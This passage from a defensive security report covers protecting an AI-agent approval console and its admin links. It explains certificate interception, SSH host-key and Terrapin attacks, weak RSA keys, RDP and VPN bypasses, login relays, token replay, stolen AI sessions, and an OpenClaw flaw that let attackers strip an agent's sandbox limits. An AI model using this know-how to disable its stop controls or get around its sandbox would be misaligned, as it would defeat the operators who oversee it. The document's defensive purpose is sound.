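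The attack began with a captive portal, the kind of login page hotels use for Wi-Fi. When a Windows computer is behind one, it tests its connection with an unencrypted web request and opens a browser window. Secret Blizzard redirected that window to a site it controlled. Microsoft thinks the site showed a certificate error, which prompted the user to download and run a program. The program, ApolloShadow, looked like an installer from the antivirus company Kaspersky. If it lacked administrator rights, it made Windows ask the user to grant them.

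With those rights, ApolloShadow installed two root certificates and changed a Firefox setting so that the browser would trust them too. It also loosened the firewall and created an administrator account whose password never expired. The group had used what looked like a certificate warning to get people to install ApolloShadow, which would then prevent real certificate warnings.

Microsoft believes the certificates exposed most of a victim's browsing, including some passwords and tokens. It infers this from what the program does and the group's position on the network. Microsoft analyses the program in detail but doesn't describe any particular intercepted session or say how many embassies the group reached.

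HSTS wouldn't have stopped the interception, because it only requires a certificate that the browser accepts. The defences have to be on the laptop or further along the path. An operator without administrator rights can't approve such an installation, and a company can block programs that aren't on an approved list. Security software can also report new root certificates, but whoever receives the alert needs to know which ones belong there, because many companies add their own so that inspection proxies can read employees' traffic. Microsoft's main advice to organisations in Moscow is to send all traffic through an encrypted tunnel.

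Mutual TLS would have helped in a more limited way. Secret Blizzard could not have relayed an embassy laptop's signature to a server that required one. But the group had also installed a program with full rights on the laptop, and such a program may be able to steal the private key or take over the browser.

### Certificates in the wrong hands

An attacker doesn't need to tamper with the laptop if a certificate authority the laptop already trusts makes a mistake. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves certificates for Google and many other sites, and someone used them to intercept people's traffic. Browsers trust many authorities, and by default any of them can issue a certificate for any name. The weakest authority can therefore endanger a console that gets its certificate from another one.

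Certificate Transparency was a response to this problem. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, and the major browsers reject a publicly trusted certificate without signed receipts from those logs. A company can watch the logs for certificates in its own name and ask for the revocation of any it didn't order. Logging doesn't stop a bad certificate from being issued, and the company will notice one only if somebody is watching the logs. The logs also make server names public, and an attacker may learn where to look from a name like "agent-approvals". The browsers don't require receipts for certificates that lead to a locally installed root, so the logs wouldn't have helped against Secret Blizzard.

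In 2023, administrators of the Russian messaging service jabber.ru discovered that somebody had been intercepting encrypted connections to its servers in Germany. Investigators confirmed 90 days of interception. The attacker's certificates had been in the public logs for months, but nobody was watching the logs, and the administrators found out only when one certificate expired and users began to see errors. The investigators suspected that the German authorities had made the hosting companies intercept the connections, though nobody has confirmed this.

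Checking a domain from several network locations, as Let's Encrypt does, would probably not have prevented the jabber.ru attack, because an attacker immediately in front of the server receives the certificate authority's requests wherever they come from. The inconvenience to website owners is small, mainly that they can't restrict the server to visitors from one country during the check.

A company can instead publish a CAA record in DNS that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for its domain. Newer options can limit issuance to one customer account at an authority. In June 2026, the CA/Browser Forum published requirements for processing these options. With such a record, the authority should refuse an attacker who diverts its check, because the request comes from the wrong account. This would probably have stopped the Softaculous certificate, since the DNS answers were correct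 throughout. It is less effective against an attacker who can also forge DNS answers, unless the domain owner signs its DNS records. The company must also update the record when it changes supplier, or its next renewal will fail.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

If revocation is unreliable, a bad certificate may keep working until it expires, which is one reason the industry is making certificates expire sooner. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for a schedule of shorter lifetimes in April 2025, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the new maximum lifetimes. The schedule also limits how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain.

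| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The 200-day limits are therefore in force now, and CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirms that they also apply to "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority checks the company's legal identity. Some authorities stay just inside the limits. For example, DigiCert issues certificates for up to 199 days and will cut this to 99 on 1 March 2027, two weeks before it has to.

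The third column matters because an attacker who passes a domain check during a brief hijack can later get another certificate from the same authority without a new check. Under the 200-day limits, the attacker could do this on the last permitted day and use that certificate for another 200 days, so one hijack could provide valid certificates for about 400 days if nobody noticed. From March 2029, the equivalent figure is 57 days. That is a large improvement, but it would have done little for Softaculous's customers, because the attacker needed only 33 hours.

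Frequent renewal is practical only if software does it. The Taiwanese authority TWCA, one of the five that abstained, thought the step from 100 days to 47 was "too drastic". In its voting statement, which appears in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that websites unable to automate their renewals might go back to unencrypted HTTP. For an approval console, the likelier problem is an automatic renewal that fails unnoticed. With HSTS, operators would lose access on the day the old certificate expired. The company should monitor the expiry date separately from the renewal software, and renew early enough to leave time for repairs.

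### Private authorities and pinning

A company can also run its own certificate authority and install the authority's root certificate on the laptops it manages. The NCSC considers this suitable for a service that the company hosts internally and only managed devices use, which describes many approval consoles. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* exclude internal authorities whose root certificates don't come with browsers or operating systems, so the new lifetimes don't apply to their certificates. These certificates don't have to appear in public logs either.

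Even if the company runs a private authority, an ordinary browser also trusts public ones, so it would still accept a certificate for console.example.com that a public authority had mistakenly issued to an attacker. The company can avoid this by giving the console a name that exists only on its internal network, since public authorities aren't allowed to issue certificates for such names. Alternatively, it can provide an app that trusts only the private root. The company must also guard the root's private key. Anyone who steals that key can impersonate any website to the company's laptops, unless the company has limited the root to its own names.

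Pinning is stricter still. The client stores the console's public key, or a particular authority's, and rejects any certificate that doesn't match, even if it passes all four checks. This stops an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate. It also stops an attacker with a hostile root, if the app doesn't make an exception for locally installed certificates and the attacker can't alter the app.

Pinning can lock out the operators themselves. If the company loses the pinned key, or replaces it after a theft, no app will connect to the real console until it is updated. The operators would lose access to their stop button, possibly during a security incident. Browsers used to let websites set pins through HTTP Public Key Pinning, but the major ones dropped it because a mistake could make a site unreachable for months. Pinning is now used mostly in dedicated apps and connections between machines.

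A company that uses pinning should also pin a spare key and keep its private key offline, so that it can switch to the spare without updating every app. Pinning a single certificate is a bad idea now that certificates change so often. Pinning a private authority's key is easier to maintain, since the console can get new certificates from that authority without changing the apps.

### Government guidance on TLS settings

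In guidance last reviewed in December 2025, the NCSC recommends TLS 1.3, TLS 1.2 or both, and tells administrators to disable versions 1.0 and 1.1. Rescorla's standard, published in July 2026, goes further and forbids compliant software from negotiating those two versions. For both recommended versions, the NCSC specifies Diffie–Hellman key exchange on the elliptic curve P-256 and AES encryption with a 128-bit key. The server can sign with either an elliptic-curve key or a 2,048-bit RSA key. If another company, such as a content delivery network, handles the TLS connection, the NCSC advises choosing the most restrictive settings available.

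TLS 1.2 is still secure with the right settings. However, a large quantum computer could break both the key exchange and the signatures that TLS relies on today, and only TLS 1.3 will get replacements that resist one. The NCSC therefore wants organisations that use only TLS 1.2 to plan their move to TLS 1.3. Replacing the key exchange is more urgent than replacing the signatures, because an attacker can record an operator's session now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, whereas a forged signature is only useful on a live connection.

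The US standards agency NIST (2026) asked for comments on its 2019 TLS guidelines, including whether servers should still have to support TLS 1.2, and announced on 19 November 2026 that it would revise them. *Comments on SP 800-52 Rev. 2 (Guidelines for TLS)* (2026), from the telecoms company Ericsson, supports making TLS 1.2 optional. It cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, that put TLS 1.2 at 2.4% of connections in June 2026, down from 4.4% a year earlier. These figures come from the public web, and old monitoring servers and agent software inside companies may use TLS 1.2 much more. Before turning it off on a console, an administrator should check the connection logs to see which operators and machines still use it.

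## Administrator access by SSH, remote desktop and VPN

The checks described so far mainly protect the operator's browser. The administrator who maintains the console's server usually connects another way, most often by SSH, and most SSH connections don't involve a certificate authority. Without one, the administrator's laptop has to get the server's key some other way, typically by accepting the first key it receives.

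### What an administrator's login is worth

An attacker who steals an operator's session can approve whatever that operator could approve. With the administrator's login, the attacker can also change who approves releases and delete the log entries that would reveal this. They can copy the private key for the console's certificate and impersonate the console from elsewhere. They can rewrite the console so that the stop button reports success but does nothing, and the operators' browsers would show no warning because they would still be connected to the real server.

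*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) notes that SSH logins often give unrestricted "root" access. An intruder can also use one server to reach others in the same organisation. The researchers found about 15 million SSH servers on the public internet in October 2023.

### How SSH identifies the server

The laptop and the server begin by exchanging their software versions, some random numbers and lists of the algorithms they accept, all unencrypted. A Diffie–Hellman exchange then gives them a shared key, but neither side knows yet whose key it has agreed on. The server therefore signs a hash with its host key, the long-term key by which an SSH server proves its identity. In simplified notation, the hash that Bäumer and colleagues describe is

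H = hash(versions ‖ proposals ‖ host key ‖ public values ‖ shared secret)

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. The proposals are the messages with each side's random numbers and algorithm lists, and the host key is the public half of the server's key pair. As in TLS, an attacker who swaps the public values can't reuse the real server's signature, because it doesn't match what the laptop has computed.

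The attacker could instead sign with a host key of their own. To catch this, the laptop compares the host key it receives with the one it has saved for that server. If they differ, OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, warns of a possible interception and by default refuses to connect. If they match, both sides switch to encryption and the administrator logs in.

### The first connection

The first time the laptop connects, it has no stored key for the server. OpenSSH shows the administrator a fingerprint, which is a 43-character hash of the host key, and asks whether to continue. An attacker on the path at that moment can present their own key, and if the administrator continues, the laptop will save it as the server's. The warning about a changed key then appears only when the attacker leaves and the laptop reaches the real server.

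First connections are fairly common, since one happens whenever an administrator gets a new laptop, a colleague takes over, or somebody sets up a new server.

The administrator could get the real fingerprint from a trusted source and compare the two, but few people seem to do so. In a 2011 article, the security researcher Peter Gutmann concluded, largely from administrators' experience, that users essentially don't verify SSH keys. Controlled studies have mostly tested whether people can compare fingerprints when asked, which is easier. In 2016, Sergej Dechand and colleagues gave 1,047 participants pairs of fingerprints in six formats, and some pairs differed only slightly. People missed more differences in the common hexadecimal format than in the others, and did best when the fingerprint was written as sentences. An administrator trying to fix a broken server at night will probably do worse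 than a participant whose only task is to compare.

Software can do the comparison instead. A company can publish its servers' fingerprints in DNS, and OpenSSH will look them up if its VerifyHostKeyDNS option is on. In a 2022 study, Sebastian Neef and Nils Wisiol found such records for only about one in 10,000 domains. More than half of those domains didn't sign their DNS records, so an attacker who could forge DNS answers could forge the fingerprints too.

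The option also had a serious flaw. Qualys (2025), a security company, found that an attacker on the path could impersonate any server to a laptop with VerifyHostKeyDNS turned on, even if the server had no fingerprint in DNS. The attacker first had to make the laptop's SSH program run out of memory. The program then mishandled the error and accepted the attacker's key without asking the user. The flaw, CVE-2025-26465, existed for about ten years and affected OpenSSH versions 6.8p1 to 9.9p1. OpenSSH (2025) fixed it in version 9.9p2 on 18 February 2025.

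The option is off by default in OpenSSH, although the operating system FreeBSD had it on by default from September 2013 to March 2023. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-26465* rates the flaw as moderate because the option is off by default and exhausting the memory is difficult. A bug report to NetBSD (2025), another operating system, recommended that it stop using the option even for its own servers because it was "not worth the risks". If the patch is installed and the DNS records are signed, the option is still better than a prompt that people answer without checking.

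### Logging in to an impostor

If the administrator has accepted the attacker's host key, the damage depends on how they log in. A password is encrypted in transit, but the encrypted connection now ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker can read the password, use it to log in to the real server, and relay the session so that everything appears normal. They can then read and change every command, or use the password to log in again later without the administrator. A one-time code doesn't prevent the relay, because the attacker can forward it before it expires.

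Logging in with a key pair is much safer. The laptop's signature covers H, the hash from the key exchange, so it is useless on any other connection, as with mutual TLS.

The attacker can still accept the administrator's signature and present an imitation of the server. The administrator might then type a password into it, for example when prompted for one before a privileged command. Some administrators also use SSH "agent forwarding" (unrelated to AI agents), which lets a remote server use the keys on their laptop to log in to other machines. An impostor could use those keys until the session ended, possibly to log in to the real console server.

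### Deleting messages from a protected session

Bäumer and colleagues published the Terrapin attack on SSH in 2023. It lets an attacker delete messages from the start of the encrypted session without either side noticing, even though the laptop has the right host key and the attacker can't decrypt anything.

SSH normally detects a missing message because each side counts the messages it has sent and received, and uses the counts in the integrity check on every encrypted message. If a message disappears, the counts no longer match and the next message fails the check. However, SSH began counting during the unencrypted handshake and did not reset the counts when encryption began. It also allowed optional messages in the handshake, including one that the recipient ignores. The server's signature doesn't cover these optional messages because it covers only the items in H.

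Suppose the server has sent three handshake messages, numbered 0 to 2. Its first two encrypted messages will be numbers 3 and 4. The attacker has added one ignorable message to the handshake, so the laptop has counted four messages and expects number 4 next. The attacker discards number 3. Number 4 then arrives and passes the check, and the session continues.

If an attacker removes an early message, the connection usually just hangs. The useful one to remove is the message in which the server lists the extensions it supports. Without it, the laptop may log in with an older signature method, and OpenSSH 9.5 doesn't turn on its protection against guessing what someone is typing from the timing of their keystrokes. The attacker still can't read or alter the administrator's commands.

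Terrapin was more harmful when combined with a bug in AsyncSSH, a Python library for SSH. AsyncSSH accepted a login request that an attacker had inserted into the handshake, so an attacker with an account on the same server could log the administrator in to that account and read everything the administrator typed.

In the October 2023 scan, 71.6% of SSH servers supported an affected encryption mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice. The researchers' website, also called *Terrapin Attack*, gives a figure of 77%. All these figures predate the fix. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers had notified had released patches. On the website, the researchers tell administrators that they probably don't need to stop other work to fix the vulnerability, since an attacker must be able to change traffic between the client and server.

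### The fix and its own flaws

OpenSSH's fix, which other vendors adopted, is strict key exchange. Both sides reset their message counts to zero when encryption begins, and they end the connection if any unnecessary message arrives during the first handshake. The fix works only if both the laptop and the server support it, so a patched laptop is still vulnerable when it connects to an old server. *SSH Strict KEX extension* (Miller, 2025), a draft internet standard from November, describes the method.

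An administrator who can't update one side can turn off the affected encryption modes and use AES-GCM. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) examined eight SSH encryption modes in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* and proved that AES-GCM resists this kind of deletion, even when the attacker can choose what the sender encrypts. But an attacker can still add messages to the handshake, so switching to AES-GCM protects less than the full fix.

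*Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten SSH servers followed the new rules. A program inserted up to two messages, chosen from 94 kinds, at every possible point in a normal handshake and recorded how each server reacted. Seven of the ten broke the rules. OpenSSH and the library for the Go programming language complied fully. Bitvise ended the connection later than the rules require, which the researchers considered safe.

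Most of the violations had no immediate use to an attacker, but two did. In Tectia SSH, a commercial product, an attacker who was on the path and had an account on the server could log the victim in to that account, much as with AsyncSSH. Strict key exchange made this attack easier because it restarted the counts at zero, so the attacker no longer had to delete a message for each one they added. The SSH server in Erlang, a platform common in telecoms equipment, had a worse flaw that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without intercepting traffic or logging in. Both vendors have released patches.

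The study covered only servers, in versions from early 2025, and a similar test of SSH clients could find other mistakes. Anyone securing an approval console should check the SSH software in appliances and network equipment as well as on ordinary servers. Cisco and NetApp both had to publish lists of products that the Erlang flaw affected.

### Old RSA host keys

A laptop that remembers a server's correct host key is safe only while nobody else has the matching private key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can compute the private key. They could then impersonate the server to every laptop that remembers the host key, without triggering a warning.

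On 19 September 2026, Weis used the AI model Claude to find the two factors of an 896-bit number from a long-running public challenge, and he published them in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle graphics processors. The previous record, 862 bits, had stood for just over two weeks.

Many old SSH servers and network devices have 1024-bit host keys. The work needed to factor a number n with the best public method grows roughly as exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)). By this formula, compared with an 896-bit number, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. The formula ignores memory and other practical limits, but it shows why the September result is bad news for 1024-bit keys and matters little for 2048-bit ones.

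Even before that result, McPherrin thought a government or another organisation with many computers could factor a 1024-bit key (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, 2026). Weis has since said that many organisations with data-centre graphics processors could do it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers lowered the cost further in November. An attacker would still have to spend that much to factor a single key, but it might be worth it for an approval console's host key that hasn't changed for ten years.

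An attacker may also be able to forge a signature without finding the private key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes such an attack on 1024-bit keys that took 1,380 years of processor time, spread over many processors and five months. It works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that most systems add before signing. SSH adds padding, so this attack doesn't apply to its host keys.

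Long keys can also be weak if the software that generated them was faulty. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes keys whose prime factors contained regular blocks of zeros, which made the factors easy to find. The researchers recovered 603 private keys and traced one pattern to a bug in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer server that also supports SSH. Updating such software doesn't repair the keys it has already generated.

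The administrator should replace any host key that is 1024 bits or was generated by faulty software, and remove the old key from every laptop that has it stored. Otherwise someone with the old key can impersonate the server to those laptops even after the server has stopped using it. Setting a higher minimum key size on the laptops also makes them reject short keys, but it cuts off old equipment that can't generate longer ones.

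Longer RSA keys may be only a temporary answer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They support the US government's call for a faster move to those standards and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Six of the ten SSH servers in the 2025 study by Bäumer and colleagues already supported a post-quantum key exchange. That exchange protects recorded sessions against later decryption, but the host key needs its own post-quantum signature method.

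### Remote desktop

Administrators of Windows servers often use Microsoft's Remote Desktop, which shows the server's screen on their laptop and sends back their typing and mouse movements. The connection uses TLS, but by default a Windows server makes and signs its own certificate, which the laptop can't trace to any authority. Unless the company's login system confirms the server's identity, the administrator sees a warning. People who see the same warning for every server learn to click through it, and will probably do the same when an attacker impersonates a server. The company can avoid this by giving its servers certificates from an internal authority, but it then has to run the authority and renew the certificates.

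A protocol called CredSSP adds a second check. The laptop and the server first prove that they both have valid login secrets, without sending the password. The laptop then sends back the TLS public key it received, protected by a key derived from that login. If an attacker has inserted their own TLS key, it won't match the server's, and the server ends the connection. If the keys match, the laptop normally sends the password, so an intruder already on the server can still steal it. Windows has modes that don't send the password, though some limit what the administrator can reach from the server.

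In 2018, researchers at the security company Preempt found a way around the CredSSP check. The laptop protected whatever public key it received, without labelling it as a key. An attacker could make a "key" that was also a valid command to the server, let the laptop protect it, and forward the result. The server then ran the command with the administrator's rights. Microsoft's patch makes the laptop send a labelled hash instead, similar to the label on the TLS 1.3 signature.

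Microsoft released the patch in March 2018 but left enforcement off at first. In May it changed the default so that updated laptops could no longer connect to unpatched servers. Many administrators were locked out of the machines they needed to update, and some turned the protection off to get back in.

None of these checks helps if an attacker tricks the administrator into connecting to the attacker's own server. A Remote Desktop connection file names a server and lists which parts of the laptop to share with it, such as its disks and clipboard. In October 2024, Microsoft reported that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian intelligence group, had emailed such files to thousands of people at more than 100 organisations. Anyone who opened one and accepted the connection gave the group's server access to the files on their computer. The connection files had valid signatures, which proved only that the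 group controlled the domain name in the certificate. An attacker could use the same method to show a console administrator a fake login screen.

The company can block connection files that arrive by email and stop laptops from making Remote Desktop connections to the wider internet. It can also turn off disk and clipboard sharing, but administrators who use these to copy files to a server will then need another method.

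### What a VPN leaves exposed

A VPN adds a layer of encryption around SSH or Remote Desktop and lets the company hide the server from the public internet, but it protects only the traffic that goes through the tunnel.

In May 2024, the security company Leviathan described TunnelVision, an attack that keeps traffic out of a VPN's tunnel. When a laptop joins a network, it requests an address, and the reply can include routes for sending traffic to particular addresses. Like BGP routers, the laptop uses the route that covers the smallest block of addresses, so an attacker on the local network can supply a route for a smaller block than the VPN's and redirect the chosen traffic to their own machine. The VPN stays connected, and the administrator sees nothing wrong.

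The diverted traffic loses the VPN's protection, but SSH still checks the host key and TLS still checks the certificate. The danger is greatest for an internal console whose owners thought the VPN was enough and used plain HTTP. The attacker could present a fake version of that console, but would need another way into the company's network to relay traffic to the real one.

A firewall on the laptop can block traffic outside the tunnel, but it can also cut off local printers and hotel Wi-Fi login pages, and the attacker can still interrupt the diverted connections. Android phones were unaffected because they ignore the kind of route the attack uses, so an administrator who has to work from a hotel could connect through an Android phone's mobile data.

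A VPN tunnel ends at a gateway, which decrypts the traffic and sends it through the company's network. An intruder on the gateway, or elsewhere on that network, has the same opportunity to intercept the connection as an attacker on café Wi-Fi. Gateways may also use the login protocol RADIUS to check with another server whether to admit a user, and some have accepted forged replies. SSH's host-key check therefore matters as much inside a VPN as outside one.

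### Securing the administration link

The best remedy for the first-connection problem is to give each server a host certificate, in which an internal authority states that the host key belongs to a named server. SSH certificates use a simpler format than TLS certificates but do the same job. Laptops that already have the authority's public key can check a new server without prompting the administrator. As with a private TLS authority, the company has to issue, renew and revoke the certificates and guard the authority's private key. Some appliances don't support host certificates.

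A company with a handful of servers can install their host keys on its laptops in advance. This needs no certificate authority and works with almost any SSH software, but somebody has to update every laptop when a server's key changes. It is worth doing even for one approval console. The company must distribute the list of keys over a connection it already trusts, because an attacker who can change the list can add their own key.

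The safest place for an administrator's private SSH key is a small hardware device that never releases the key and requires a touch for each use. Malicious software on the laptop can't copy the key, and the company can turn off password logins, so an impostor has no SSH password to steal. Each administrator needs a spare device in case they lose one. Scheduled jobs run without anyone there to touch the device, so they need separate keys with narrower rights. Old servers may not accept this kind of key.

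The company can also make all administrators connect through one entry server, and have the console's server reject SSH connections from anywhere else. The company then has only one machine to expose, patch and watch closely. But an attacker who takes over the entry server may gain access to everything behind it, and if it fails, nobody can log in. If the entry server only forwards the connection, the administrator's laptop can check the console server's host key itself, but the entry server can't record what the administrator does. Decrypting the session to record it makes the entry server a man in the middle, although with the company's permission. For an approval console, it is probably safer to forward the connection and keep the records elsewhere.

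An administrator's laptop should refuse any server whose host key is unknown or has changed, with no option to continue. Automated scripts and AI agents need the same rule, since they often run with host-key checks turned off. Most changed keys have an innocent cause, usually that someone has rebuilt the server, so the rule will sometimes lock administrators out of a machine they urgently need. Host certificates prevent most of these lockouts, because the rebuilt server can get a new certificate from the same authority. The company should also have a second way in, such as the hosting provider's management page, and test it before an emergency. Without one, an administrator who has to stop an agent quickly will be tempted to delete the remembered key and accept the next one without checking it.

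## How logins, session tokens and API keys are captured, replayed or replaced

An administrator who logs in with a key pair never sends the server a secret that an impostor could reuse. But many operators still sign in to their console with a password and a one-time code, then rely on a session token. An attacker who obtains that token no longer needs to be on the network path, and can use it from another location while the operator is away.

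### Four ways to misuse a credential

The simplest attack is to copy a secret. If the operator types a password into a fake console, the attacker can keep it and log in later. The attacker can also copy and reuse an agent's API key if the agent sends it over a connection the attacker can decrypt.

An attacker who replays a token doesn't need to log in. The attacker attaches the operator's stolen session cookie to a request from another computer, and the console records the approval of version 2.4 as the operator's. Microsoft's *token theft playbook* explains that this works even if the user had to pass a multi-factor check, because the token counts as proof of passing it. The definition of a replay attack in NIST's *Glossary* also covers an attacker who resends the service's old messages to the user, such as last week's clean test results.

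Substitution means swapping one valid credential for another. Suppose the company's hosted console relies on a separate login service, which gives the browser a signed statement of who has logged in. An attacker with an account on the same console could trick the operator's browser into submitting the attacker's statement. The operator would then be in the attacker's account, looking at whatever agents the attacker had put there, and might save an API key in it. NIST describes the general technique as injecting a login statement into a vulnerable site. To prevent it, the console should check that the statement names this console and contains a random value that this browser received when it started the login.

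An attacker can also change the result of a login check or the login details stored for an account. They might turn a "wrong password" reply into an acceptance, or use a few minutes of access to the operator's account to enrol their own phone as a second factor. With that phone and the password, they could still approve releases after the stolen session had expired.

### How a look-alike site relays a login

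The real console is at console.example.com, and the operator receives a link to console-example.com. The attacker owns the second domain and has a valid certificate for it, so the browser gives no warning. When the operator opens the link, the attacker's machine fetches the real login page and sends it to the operator's browser.

The operator types a password, which the attacker's machine passes to the real console. When the console asks for a one-time code, the attacker's machine relays the request to the operator and forwards the code they enter. The console accepts the code and issues a session token to the attacker's machine, because that is the machine that logged in. The operator may then see the real console, or an error message suggesting they try again later.

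A one-time code expires quickly and works only once, which stops someone who copied a code yesterday but not an attacker who relays it within a second or two. According to NIST, the underlying reason is that typing in a code doesn't tie it to a particular connection. The six digits are the same whether they come from the operator's laptop or the attacker's machine. A prompt on the operator's phone has much the same weakness, because the operator is trying to log in and expects to see one.

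The victim visits this attacker's fake page, so the attacker doesn't have to hijack a router or a network route. In one campaign that Microsoft investigated, people reached the fake page through manipulated search results or adverts. Bookmarking the console therefore helps, as does a password manager that fills in the password only at the right domain name. An operator in a hurry can still copy and paste the password into the fake page.

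### The 2026 token-replay campaign

Between 14 July and 22 September 2026, an attacker used stolen Microsoft 365 tokens to break into 97 accounts at 79 organisations. The figures come from the security company Huntress, as reported in The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026). The attacker tried tokens in bulk, signing in successfully 497 times and failing more than 200,000 times. Many of the failed attempts probably used expired tokens.

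*Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, 2026) describes one session that appeared at the attacker's server 12 minutes after the victim reached the multi-factor prompt, and another that took four minutes. The attacker used six internet addresses in turn, so blocking any one of them would have ended at most one phase of the campaign.

The attacker then tried to keep this access. They registered at least 48 fake computers in the victims' Microsoft directories. In 19 organisations, they removed the victim's multi-factor methods and added a new one within three hours of the first sign-in. They also created inbox rules that deleted or hid messages, in one case to conceal a payroll-related email to an accountant. A single rule of this kind could delete every alert that the console emails to an operator.

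Huntress attributes the tokens to relay pages like the one above, device-code phishing, and social engineering during an ordinary login. The published totals don't separate the three, so the 97 accounts shouldn't all be counted as interceptions.

Device-code phishing abuses a login method for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard, and it doesn't need a relay. Normally, the device shows a short code, the user enters it on a phone at the genuine sign-in page, and the device receives a token. A phisher starts this process on their own computer and sends the code to the victim with a plausible story. The victim enters it at Microsoft's real site and passes every check, and the phisher's computer receives the token. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* points out that most Microsoft 365 customers have never explicitly blocked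 login methods like this one.

Criminals can rent device-code phishing as a service. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes one of the most popular services, which Microsoft and its partners disrupted in September. Attackers were still using the method in November, when a single operation used it to register 468 rogue devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). A company can block device-code logins, but command-line tools often use them, so it should first check which of its agents and scripts would stop working.

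### AI sessions stolen by malware

The best public figures on stolen AI sessions cover theft by infostealers, not interception. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys from a user's computer and sends them to a criminal, who typically sells them. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the infostealer takes the token from the computer where the browser stores it.

Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* (September 2026) examines a collection of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which somebody released free on Telegram on 2 August. The researchers found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the machines, and 164 of those tokens had not expired when the collection was released. In a separate search for other token formats, they found 1,843 unexpired tokens, including many from OpenAI. They also found 24 working API keys for four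 AI services.

Okta's claim that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if a Google login counts as AI-related. Google tokens were on 4,144 of the machines, but a Google login covers email, documents and other services as well as AI. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. An unexpired token also may not work, because the provider could have ended the session early. Okta sells a product that detects stolen sessions, so its general conclusions call for some care, though its counts are specific and plausible.

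Thieves mostly seem to want AI use that somebody else pays for. Okta mentions one organisation that lost nearly $1 million this way. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026), Anthropic found that intruders had used stolen sessions to consume customers' usage allowances. The malware that stole the sessions was unrelated to Claude and hadn't come through Anthropic's service. Where an account also controls an agent remotely, someone who bought a stolen session for its usage allowance might find they can steer the agent too.

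Spending caps limit what a thief can do with an API key, and many services can restrict a key to certain internet addresses. An address restriction suits an agent on a fixed server, but it suits operators less well unless they all connect through the company's VPN, because they work from home, hotels and phones.

### A control page that gave away its token

A tool can also send its credential to an attacker by mistake. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, runs on the user's computer and has a browser control page. The page connects to a local server, called the gateway, and uses a stored token to prove that it may give commands.

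The address of that server could come from the link that opened the page. Before version 2026.1.29, the page didn't check the address or ask the user about it. Anyone who clicked a malicious link therefore opened their own control page, which immediately connected to the attacker's server and sent it the token. Encryption wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's server could have had a valid certificate for its own name, and the page didn't check whether that server should receive the token.

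GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that an attacker with the token could connect to the victim's control server, change the agent's sandbox and tool settings, and run programs on the computer. These settings limit what the agent may do, so the attacker could remove the restrictions before giving the agent orders. The attack worked even if the control server accepted connections only from the same computer, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection.

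According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw in late January 2026. OpenClaw released the fix shortly before the details became public. The control page now asks the user to confirm a new server address before it connects, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). This is a big improvement, but it depends on the user recognising a wrong address, and users may click through the prompt as they do with certificate warnings. A company could go further and configure a fixed list of permitted servers. It could also use a token that works only with a private key, so that the token alone would be useless to whoever received it.

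### Turning a rejection into an acceptance

Blast-RADIUS, which researchers published in 2024, lets an attacker log in without stealing a password or a token. It targets RADIUS, the protocol that VPN gateways, network switches and some servers use to check logins with a central server. The central server replies with an acceptance or a rejection. To show that the reply is genuine, it adds a checksum, which in simplified form is

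checksum = MD5(reply ‖ shared secret)

The central server uses MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, to compute a checksum from its reply and a secret that only it and the gateway know. The gateway repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker on the path between them doesn't know the secret, so they shouldn't be able to produce a valid checksum for a forged acceptance.

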